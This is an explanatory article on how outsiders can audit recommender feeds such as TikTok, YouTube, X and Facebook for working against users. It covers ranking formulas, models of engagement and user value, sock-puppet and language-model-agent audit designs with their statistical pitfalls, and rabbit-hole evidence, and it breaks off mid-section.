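# Auditing recommender systems from outside: can outsiders tell whether a feed works against its users?

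## What would it mean for a recommender to work against its users?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems fill the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You feed. Large platforms use them because they hold many more posts than anyone could read. Most recommender systems still build on two older designs. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users have engaged with, while content-based systems recommend items that resemble what the same user engaged with before. Most platforms now combine the two, as Howard, Neudert, Gallacher and colleagues report in *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a survey of methods for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

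Social media platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will watch, like, reply, share or otherwise react. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) grant that such reactions are often an effective proxy for what people want, but add that ranking by them can reward people for making content that is misleading, sensational, outrageous or addictive.

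On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission argued that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more similar content the feed recommends, and that this can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Officials described the case as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. TikTok can still contest the preliminary findings.

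A feed's defenders can argue that it works for its users because it gives them more of what they choose to watch. The strength of that argument depends on what the ranking maximises and on what counts as serving a user.

### How a feed gets made

X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May 2026 version of the accompanying documentation (X, 2026) describes a sequence that most large platforms follow in some form.

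When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from the rest of the platform. To find these, a retrieval model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Facebook splits this work between separate systems. The one described in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* handles posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and uses a lightweight model to cut the inventory to about 500 posts. The one described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* supplies public content the user is likely to find interesting or engage with. Later stages cannot bring back a post dropped at this one. X also removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

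The next step is prediction. For each remaining candidate, X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions. The platform welcomes most of them (a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read), but four are complaints: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The inputs are mainly implicit signals (behaviour such as watch time), with fewer explicit signals (deliberate feedback). Meta's listed predictions include the chance that a user will scroll past a post, based partly on how often the user has quickly scrolled past posts from the same friend in the previous seven days.

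The system then has to turn many probabilities into one ranking, and for this it uses a value model, a formula that gives each predicted reaction a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the reaction)

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the user and the predictions stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from a user and a 2% chance of getting a reply, while post B has a 6% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 0.5, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so A ranks first. If a reply is worth 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and B scores 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86, so B ranks first. B overtakes A once a reply is worth more than two thirds of a like.

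Negative weights can undo this. If B has a 1% chance of being reported and a report counts for −60, B's score falls from 0.86 to 0.26, back below A's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that Twitter's published formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, but also that platforms change their weights frequently.

Platforms also adjust the feed after scoring posts. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list, and then runs a second filter for spam, violence and deleted posts. According to Meta's *Explaining ranking*, Facebook spaces out posts of the same type, and its systems remove or demote content that they predict to be objectionable under the company's policies. X uses a separate module to insert and position advertisements,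 and Facebook's advertisements come from outside the two systems above. So a user who sees five angry posts in a row may be seeing the effect of the weights, retrieval or a filter that missed something, or their friends may simply have posted angry things that day.

### Which objective?

A feed doesn't have a single objective. Ovadya and Thorburn count four levels of optimisation in and around a recommender, which they call the optimisation stack. First, engineers design the system, deciding which reactions to predict, what data to collect and how to weight the predictions. They often settle such questions with A/B tests, experiments that give some users a changed version and compare the outcomes. Second, training adjusts the prediction models to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from what users actually did. Third, ranking selects the posts with the highest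 scores under the value model. Fourth, people pursue their own ends, as creators shape posts to win reach and readers decide what to look at.

This scheme has no level for the business goal, such as revenue or growth. It belongs above the other levels, since somebody has to choose the metric for judging whether an A/B test succeeded.

A change to Facebook Reels, a short-video feed, involves all of these levels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Judged by the answers, the company's earlier rules of thumb for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as a match were a match according to users. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers,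 which raised precision to 63.2%, and fed its output into the final value formula. The formula now modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

Whether Reels optimises for what users say they want depends on where an outsider looks. The new model's training loss does optimise for it, but in the value formula, stated interest is one consideration among many. The top-tier metric Meta uses to report that the change succeeded is retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Because the measures all improved together, an outsider can't tell from this case what Meta would have done if satisfaction had risen and retention had fallen.

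The levels can also come to differ without anyone intending it. If a team keeps only the changes that raise time spent, after enough rounds the weights will favour time spent, even though nobody wrote that aim into a formula. An auditor who read only the formula would not see why the weights favour it.

### What counts as serving the user

Objective misalignment is a gap between what a recommender's ranking maximises and what serves its users. Auditors have to state how they judge what serves users, because the available standards lead to different conclusions.

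Revealed preference treats behaviour as evidence of what users want, so a user who watches a video to the end wanted to watch it. Stated preference relies on what users say they want to see when someone asks them. A wellbeing standard is based on whether people are better off, for instance in mood or mental health, rather than on what they do or say. If someone watches one video about loneliness after another, a feed that supplies more of them serves that person well by revealed preference. By stated preference, it does so only if they say they want more. In the TikTok case, the European Commission applies a wellbeing standard, under which the feed's close fit to behaviour is the problem.

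All three measures have problems. Behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. Survey answers are scarce, and people who answer may differ from those who don't. Wellbeing changes slowly and for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an app.

Researchers at Meta have measured part of the gap between users' behaviour and their stated preferences. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large video feed in 18 countries. Some users said how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen; others said whether the video was worth their time, or how well it matched their interests. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Users' stated intention to return shared very little information with any of the usual engagement signals, though the researchers point out that surveys and behavioural logs would differ somewhat in any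 case.

They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model that used behaviour and background data was right 78.0% of the time, and adding the stated intention to return raised this to 83.0%. Adding either the "worth your time" answer (78.0%) or the interest-match answer (78.2%) instead produced no significant gain. These figures suggest that a team that cares only about tomorrow's visit would have little reason to ask whether today's was worthwhile. The comparison concerns single answers, though, and the Reels test suggests that a weak predictor of one person's return can still be useful for ranking. The intention to return is also an imperfect measure of what users want, because a person can expect to be back tomorrow and wish they wouldn't be.

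### When more engagement means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model of that last possibility. It starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome the refill. The paper deliberately assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, to show that problems can arise without greed.

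In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. With probability p, the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to it and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. After each item, it still wants more with probability q, the "span" of the content. An item is worth v on average until the reflective self has had enough, and nothing after that. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

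A session therefore has two stretches. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. During the second the user has had enough but keeps scrolling on impulse, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Together:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value would be negative, the reflective self stays away and the session length is zero.

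For example, if W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, then with no moreishness (p = 0) sessions average 5 items and the user gains 2.5. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens sessions to 6 items but reduces the gain to 1.5. At p ≈ 0.71, sessions reach 7.5 items and the gain is zero. At any higher p, the user stops using the platform altogether. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.87, so that the content stays interesting for longer, sessions also average 7.5 items, but the user gains 3.75.

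Users stay equally long in the two cases, but in one of them they get nothing out of it. Anyone who sees only session length cannot tell the cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a third-party browser plug-in built to re-rank a feed for the user's benefit would end up favouring engaging content if it relied only on behaviour.

None of this is a general case against engagement. Content that hooks the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point and then diverge. The paper proves that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. It also proves that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. A drawn-out series of instructional videos where a short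 one would have done is an example of the second case. Surveys can help to tell good engagement from bad. If users report more value from longer sessions up to some length and less beyond it, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Comparing the time people say they would like to spend with the time they do spend gives a rough measure of moreishness.

Two assumptions limit what the model can show about real feeds. First, it treats items as independent draws from a fixed pool, so the feed never adapts to what a user has just watched, and the kind of spiral the Commission describes cannot occur. Second, it counts the reflective self's wishes as the user's real preferences. One could object that considered answers are partly aspiration, and that an hour of idle scrolling may be just what a tired person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they are adopting a perspective here,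 and an auditor who does the same should also say so.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Criticism of recommenders tends to run together several claims. In rising order of strength:

1. The feed responds to engagement. Two accounts that differ only in what they watch will receive different recommendations. Platforms say this themselves, and X's documentation describes little else.
2. The feed amplifies some content, which means that this content appears more often than it would in a chosen baseline. The usual baseline is chronological: recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. It is not neutral, since, as Howard and colleagues observe, it directs attention to frequent posters and to people in nearby time zones.
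3. The feed departs from what users want. This takes a standard as well as a measurement, and a feed can pass on behaviour and fail on survey answers.
4. The objective is the cause. What the ranking maximises, at some level of the stack, produces the departure, and it would shrink if the objective changed.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. If a user watches hiking videos and the feed supplies more of them, it is responding to engagement and probably amplifying hiking, but the user may be delighted. In the example of the two posts, a reply weight of 10 amplifies the post that provokes more replies, relative to a formula with a lower weight. Whether this departs from what the user wants depends on whether they enjoy arguments. The claim about the objective is the hardest to establish from outside, because inaccurate predictions, the supply of posts and users' own choices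 can all produce the same patterns in a feed.

According to the public summary of the TikTok findings, the feed responds to engagement and the result can damage mental health. One official went further, telling journalists that the investigation was addressing a business model built primarily on user engagement, as Martin reported. That remark is about the goal behind the ranking, so it needs more support than a record of what the feed recommended.

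### What outsiders can reach

External access means access that doesn't depend on the platform's cooperation. Researchers can see feeds as users do by recruiting volunteers or by running sock puppets, which are accounts that imitate users to record what the system recommends. Users can donate copies of the records a platform holds on them, answer surveys, or agree to experiments on their feeds. Some documents are public, including descriptions of ranking systems and, in X's case, code. EU law also compels some disclosure. Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers, who are approved by regulators, a route to data that platforms do not publish.

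Outsiders normally cannot see the data that would answer the question most directly: the probabilities that the models assigned to a given post, the candidates that were not recommended, the current weights, and the results of A/B tests and the metric used to decide them. Howard and colleagues stress that a platform can monitor its recommendations in real time and run experiments on live users, whereas an outsider with test accounts has to create them by hand, keep them clear of spam detection and invent plausible behaviour for them. They estimate that academic work may trail the platforms' own findings by two to five years.

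Outsiders learn less from published code than they might hope. X discloses the form of its scoring formula and which actions count for and against a post, but its documentation omits the weights' values, and the trained model released with the code is a miniature version. When X released the code, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that publishing part of it would bring clarity, because the role of X's AI model Grok in choosing posts remained unclear.

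## How is a sock-puppet audit built, and what can make it mislead?

Researchers were using invented people to test institutions long before recommender feeds existed. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names, some suggesting a white applicant and others a Black one. If employers treat the two groups differently, the name is the likely reason, because the CVs are otherwise equivalent.

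In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar audits of internet platforms and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw or collect the users' records. A scraping audit uses a program to send the platform repeated queries and save the results. A sock-puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit uses paid or volunteer testers instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, also lists the API audit, which uses a platform's interface for programmers.

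Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because they expected US computer-crime law to hinder the use of automated fake accounts, or sock puppets. Researchers have since built many sock puppets anyway, because they offer more control. A volunteer's feed reflects years of history that the researcher doesn't know, whereas a sock puppet has done only what it was programmed to do, so two puppets can differ in a single respect. The drawback is that the audit records a program's feed rather than a person's, and choices about how the program behaves can create a finding or hide one.

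### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can use test accounts to find out whether an account that watches dieting videos to the end receives more of them than an account that skips them. This doesn't show whether the feed is bad for people who worry about their weight, because a test account has no wishes or wellbeing to check the feed against. A sock-puppet audit can therefore show that a feed responds to engagement or amplifies something, but not that the feed departs from what anyone wants.

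The auditor then picks an outcome to measure, such as the share of videos on a topic or the overlap between two accounts' feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier work and found that switching the evaluation metric alone could lead to completely different findings.

Other design choices can also affect what an audit finds. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) cites two audits that disagreed about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. The two differed in how they kept accounts logged in, how much of each video they played and which videos they started from.

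### Creating the accounts

Each new account needs an email address, and sometimes a phone number or a solved captcha, so auditors are tempted to reuse old ones. But an earlier run can affect a later one if the platform recognises the account, the browser or the phone, a problem called carry-over. For the TikTok audit in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) reset the advertising identifiers of their simulated phones and wiped the app's data before creating accounts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from computers in Kyrgyzstan, used each puppet only once. One sign of carry-over is a new account that receives an unusual amount of an earlier run's topic before it has watched anything.

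Chandio and colleagues tested cheaper ways to run sock puppets on YouTube. They found no significant difference between recommendations to logged-in accounts and to browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies. Clearing an account's watch history changed its recommendations, which suggests auditors can reuse accounts for some purposes. However, the researchers did not check what else Google might have kept.

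An auditor also has to choose between the website and the mobile app. Bots are easier to run on a website, and most TikTok audits have used one. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, a TikTok audit published in 2026, compared paired accounts of minors and adults through a desktop browser. But about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and Kaplan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the feed behaves the same on both. Mosnar and colleagues found that following an account through TikTok's website did not seem to work, even for accounts that were not bots. An auditor using the website could mistake a faulty follow button for evidence that following has little influence on the feed.

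Platforms also look for fake accounts. They may suspend them or shadow-ban them (limit them without telling the owner). Suspensions distort a comparison if they affect some groups of accounts more than others. If accounts that watch extreme videos are suspended sooner, the later days of the record will come mostly from accounts with milder tastes. Shadow-bans are harder to spot because the bot keeps running as normal. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The records suggested that in some scenarios the recommender may not have used the bots' likes and follows at all.

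### Seeding an interest and fixing the behaviour

A new account has no history, so the auditor usually gives it an interest. In each run of their audit, Kaplan and colleagues had one account search for a topic, such as cooking, and watch the first 25 results. The account then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the others after 0.2 to 2 seconds. A baseline account, run at the same time, searched for nothing and skipped every video.

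The last video a puppet watches can affect its recommendations more than all the earlier ones. Chandio and colleagues trained YouTube puppets on 32 videos, either popular or fringe, then opened one more video, the seed, and followed recommendations from it ten steps deep. They compared crawls with different settings and subtracted the variation between crawls with identical settings. Swapping a popular seed for a fringe one shifted the average view count of recommended videos by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the training videos, while swapping all 32 training videos shifted it by only 0.8 or 1.8 million. An audit that starts its crawl from a conspiracy video may therefore mostly measure what YouTube recommends alongside conspiracy videos to any viewer.

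They found no significant effect from cutting the share of each training video watched from 100% to 50%, from 50% to 25%, or from 25% to 10%. Watching less could save auditors a great deal of computing time, but each comparison used only four crawls per setting. For the step from 50% to 25%, the 95% interval for the effect on average views ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million, so the data don't rule out a large difference. The result also doesn't hold on TikTok, where Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer made personalisation stronger.

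A bot following a rule such as "watch cooking videos, skip the rest" has to recognise a cooking video. Auditors increasingly give this job to a language model. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, GPT-4.1 judged each video from its title and description. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) also gave a model the transcript and on-screen text, and asked for the video's stance as well as its topic. If the model mistakes a restaurant advertisement for a cooking video, the record contains a false entry. The bot also watches the advertisement, which may lead TikTok to send more like it.

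Su, Chen and colleagues, in *AuditAgent*, hand over more of the work to language models. An auditor configures the task and demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping. The agents learn to reproduce these even when the layout of the app changes, then build up a preference, browse the feed while logging what they see, and produce a report. One of its warning signs is for a filter bubble, a feed that has narrowed to a few subjects:

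indicator = (items on the chosen topics after the agent watched them − items before) ÷ all items monitored

Su and colleagues describe a tool but don't report results from an audit. The tool reports a filter bubble if its indicator exceeds a threshold. The indicator measures only how strongly a feed responds to behaviour, so it would also flag a feed its user loved.

### Recording and labelling the feed

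Even recording what a feed shows can change it. The simplest way to get a TikTok video's web address is to press "Share", but TikTok might treat that as a sign of interest. Kaplan and colleagues instead intercepted the data passing between the app and TikTok's servers.

The auditor then labels what the accounts saw, and labelling mistakes can shrink a real effect. Suppose 4% of posts in a chronological feed are toxic and 6% in the algorithmic feed, a 50% increase. A classifier catches 80% of toxic posts but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag 5.1% of posts in the chronological feed and 6.7% in the algorithmic one, an increase of only 30%. The classifier can also produce a false difference if it makes different mistakes in the two feeds, for example because one contains more sarcasm. Auditors can check for this by hand-labelling a sample from each feed and comparing the classifier's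 error rates.

### Comparing with a control

Feeds change by the hour as people post, and platforms constantly test new versions on some users. A bot that ran on Monday is a poor comparison for one that ran on Thursday. Mosnar and colleagues therefore ran every personalised bot alongside a control bot. In one scenario both bots did exactly the same things, so any difference between their feeds had to be noise. A difference in another scenario can be attributed to what the bots did differently only if it exceeds that noise.

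Chandio and colleagues ran their crawls within a few seconds of each other and sent all requests to servers in the same region. Kaplan and colleagues went further by cloning accounts, so that they could treat copies with the same history differently from then on.

Even a well-controlled audit's results apply only to the period in which it ran. A 2022 audit of TikTok by Boeker and Urman found that following accounts influenced the feed most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in early 2025, they found that watching videos had the strongest influence. The repeat took them about nine person-months. The ranking may have changed between the two audits, but the website, the content and parts of the method had also changed, and the faulty follow button alone could explain some of the difference.

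### Why 400 videos can be worth 80

Audits often report how many videos their puppets saw, but a large total can mislead because videos in one feed are not independent of each other. Suppose two identical puppets are programmed to favor dieting videos, and one happens to receive three of them in its first ten videos. It watches them, gets more, and watches those too. By the two-hundredth video, that early coincidence may have made the two feeds quite different.

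Statisticians express the cost of this as a design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of videos per account, and ρ measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. When ρ = 0 the videos are independent, and when ρ = 1 all of an account's videos are the same in the relevant respect, so a second one adds no information.

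If two accounts are each shown 200 videos and ρ is 0.02, an illustrative value, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The 400 observations then carry as much information as about 80 independent ones. If a fifth of the videos are about dieting, the margin of error on that share grows from about 4 percentage points to about 9.

Collecting more videos from the same accounts adds little information. With ρ at 0.02, one account can never provide more information than 50 independent videos (1/ρ), however long it runs. Spreading the same 400 videos over 20 accounts would lower the design effect to 1.38, making them equivalent to about 290 independent videos. More accounts also make it possible to estimate ρ, which is barely possible with two. An auditor who treats every video as independent will find statistically significant differences between accounts that differ only by chance.

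### Auditing a platform whose objective is known

Even a carefully controlled audit may give the wrong answer, and nobody outside the platform has the correct answer to check it against. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) avoided this problem by simulating a platform, so they knew exactly what the ranking maximised.

They trained models to predict likes and retweets from records that volunteers had collected on Twitter with a browser add-on. They then simulated feeds for 6,363 real accounts that had taken part in French political discussion. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days. One version of the feed took the previous 18 hours of tweets from accounts the user followed and ranked them by the probability of a like plus the probability of a retweet. The other showed the same tweets newest first.

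The number of followed accounts strongly affected the results. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the engagement-based one. When the number of followed accounts matched that of real users, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit whose puppets followed few accounts would find that ranking made the median tweet less than twice as old, when for realistic users it made it almost six times as old. Someone who follows few accounts soon runs out of new tweets, so even a newest-first feed has to show old ones. About three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in one earlier audit followed between 55 and 59.

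The paper is less clear about the variety of authors in a feed. At one point it says that an audit whose puppets follow few accounts may overestimate the difference between the two rankings, but its figures and discussion indicate that the difference grows as users follow more accounts.

Short sessions, by contrast, made the effect of ranking look larger. Engagement-based ranking reduced the variety of authors by 40% in the top 10 tweets, but by 30% over sessions of realistic length, which had a median of 30 tweets. Both feeds drew on the same pool, so a user who scrolled to the end would have seen the same tweets in both.

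The simulation also shows how an average can mislead. Across all users, engagement-based ranking showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. The ranking objective contained nothing about politics, but an auditor might take this average for a bias towards the right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split users by their leanings, they found that ranking mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party.

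The choice of outcome could even determine whether an auditor reported amplification or suppression. Among far-left users, tweets by members of the left-wing party LFI appeared 34% more often under engagement-based ranking, but about 10% fewer users saw at least one, because ranking had concentrated these tweets on fewer people.

These percentages aren't estimates for the real Twitter. The simulated ranking used only two reactions and only posts from accounts the user followed, and a user's behaviour on one day didn't affect the next day's feed. The simulation is useful because it shows how much a result can change when only the audit changes.

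### Language-model agents on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe the largest attempt so far to make puppets behave less mechanically in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook, based on US census data and a Pew Research Center typology of voters. The language model GPT-4o then played each persona on X. For every post, it received the text and the persona's description, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

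The plan called for 1,120 accounts, with 80 for each persona split into four groups of 20. Accounts in one group showed X the persona's own details. In each of the other three groups, the researchers changed one detail visible to X: the location (through the account's internet address), the age (through the date of birth) or the gender (through the display name). All 80 accounts had the same instructions for how to behave, so an account might have the date of birth of someone over 65 but act like someone in their thirties.

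This design targets a precisely defined quantity, which statisticians call an estimand:

effect for a persona = average outcome with the changed signal − average outcome with the original signal, under the same behaviour policy

When researchers compare real older and younger users, they mix any difference in how X treats the groups with any difference in how the groups behave. Giving the agents the same fixed policy removes the second difference, but their actions can still differ. If X shows the "older" account different posts at the start, the agent will react to those posts, and the feeds may diverge further. The estimand includes this further divergence.

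Verification problems meant that only 826 accounts went live. They ran between 5 and 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election, and were active for 13 days on average. The researchers found no sign that accounts in one group dropped out sooner than those in another. Each account had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, half in the algorithmic For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed. To compare the two feeds, the researchers used an amplification ratio:

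amplification = (share of posts in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

They averaged the daily shares for each account, then averaged across accounts, so that very active accounts did not dominate. A result of 0% means a kind of post was equally common in both feeds.

| Kind of post | Share in Following | Amplification, all accounts (95% interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
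|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to +16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

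A ratio can make a small change look large. Toxic posts had the highest amplification ratio, but their share of the feed rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, from 3.9% to about 5.4%. Political posts had a much lower ratio, but their share rose by about 5 points, from 38% to about 43%.

The interval for toxic posts is wide even though the agents reacted to more than 240,000 posts, because accounts that share a persona resemble each other and are not independent. The researchers therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole personas, and there were only 14. The split by politics rests on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas. Intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow, so the contrast in toxic posts needs to be repeated with more personas.

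Right-leaning posts gained by a similar amount among both kinds of persona. Morosini and colleagues consider this consistent with a general tilt in what X shows, rather than personalisation towards each user's own views. However, a tilt that reaches both camps can arise without any political aim in the ranking objective. In the French simulation, engagement-based ranking also amplified some far-right politicians in the feeds of far-left users, apparently because both groups were hostile to elites.

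X also influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline, because the agents chose whom to follow from a page of accounts it suggested. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the agents didn't follow, so the ratio reflects a different pool of posts as well as a different order.

The results for age, gender and location were weaker. Averaged over personas, two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level: personas displaying an older age got more additional toxic posts in the For You feed, and those displaying a more urban location got fewer additional polarising ones. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. Joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. X probably responds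 to some of these signals, but the results don't reliably show which signal matters for whom, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

### Do the agents behave like people?

In some respects the agents clearly did not behave like human users. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 5.8% and followed an author only 13 times in the experiment. The volunteers whose records Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used had liked about 0.5% of the tweets they were shown, about a tenth of the agents' rate. The comparison is rough because those volunteers were a different group using an earlier version of the platform. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since they required the agents to engage with at least one post in five. The agents engaged with 63%. GPT-4o also judged each post with no memory of earlier ones.

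How much the agents' odd habits matter depends on the question. When an audit measures the effects of age, gender and location, both sides of the comparison share those habits, so any bias that adds the same amount to each side cancels out. The bias may not cancel out when the audit measures amplification. If X treats opening the replies as a sign of interest, agents that do so for every second post could lead X to show them more arguments.

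On the accounts' first day, For You already amplified toxic posts by 38% and polarising posts by 48%, compared with 39% and 32% over the whole period. By then the agents' habits had had only a few sessions to shape the feed, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of the amplification. But all the accounts were new, and X may rely on different signals for someone who has used it for years.

Howard and colleagues had already raised this problem in *Evaluating recommender systems*. They judged sock puppets most useful for studying roughly the first 10 to 20 interactions after someone joins a platform, and warned that findings become less valid as the simulated history gets longer. Some auditors now have their bots replay what real people watched instead of inventing a history.

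## Do feeds lead users somewhere they would not have gone?

Invented users can't settle whether a recommender takes people to material they would not otherwise have watched, so replaying real histories matters most for this question. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep users engaged. The next year, a journalist's investigation followed one user's drift into the alt-right through YouTube and helped the idea spread, as *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) recounts. People now call such a path a rabbit hole.

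The term covers two effects that an auditor has to distinguish. A feed narrows when it gives a user more and more of what already interests them, as when a viewer of conservative news ends up seeing nothing else. It pushes when it moves the user beyond that interest, to something they would not have chosen on their own. If the same viewer ends up watching white nationalists, the feed may have pushed them there, or they might have found those videos without it.

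Narrowing takes very little. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) describes a recommender that knows one fact about a user, the share of some category B in their viewing history, and treats it as the probability of recommending another B video:

p = number of B videos in the history ÷ length of the history

The user picks at random from whatever appears. Suppose the history covers the last 50 videos and 5 of them, in no particular order, belong to category B. If chance brings a few more, B's share of the history rises and the recommender shows more of it. B disappears permanently if chance brings none for long enough that its share falls to zero. Eventually about one such user in ten has a feed of nothing but B, and the rest have none. Neither the recommender nor the user favours B, and its average share across users stays at about 10%. An auditor who saw only the users with all-B feeds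 could easily mistake this for radicalisation.

### The Wall Street Journal's TikTok accounts

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal investigated TikTok with over a hundred bots, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The newspaper gave each bot an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests into the app. 9to5Mac reported that the bots checked each video's hashtags and images, stopped to watch the videos that matched their interests, and rewatched some of them.

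One bot, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. The 15th video it saw, less than three minutes in, was about losing people from your life, and the bot watched it twice. TikTok showed it another sad video 23 videos later. After about 80 videos, TikTok began to offer more videos about relationships. The bot swiped past those about missing an ex and lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. From video 224 on, after about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos in its feed were about sadness or depression.

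The Journal's experiment is good evidence that watch time alone can narrow a TikTok feed quickly. It is weak evidence that TikTok pushes users toward topics they would not have chosen, because the bot was shown what its script told it to watch. When TikTok showed it videos about relationships and the bot skipped them, the feed switched to other topics. TikTok objected that the bots did not behave like real users. That clearly matters in one respect, because a script never gets bored, feels worse and closes the app, or looks for something funny. The Journal partly answered this objection by giving some bots diverse interests, and their feeds also narrowed quickly.

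Narrowing a feed can still harm someone, as the European Commission argued about the For You feed in November 2026. But a person who feels low may also search for sad videos, and kentucky_96 can't show how many that person would have watched on a feed that ignored the signal.

### 100,000 accounts on autoplay

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, looked for both effects at a much larger scale. They scored each video's politics by looking up who had shared it on Twitter, and which well-known partisan figures those people followed:

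slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

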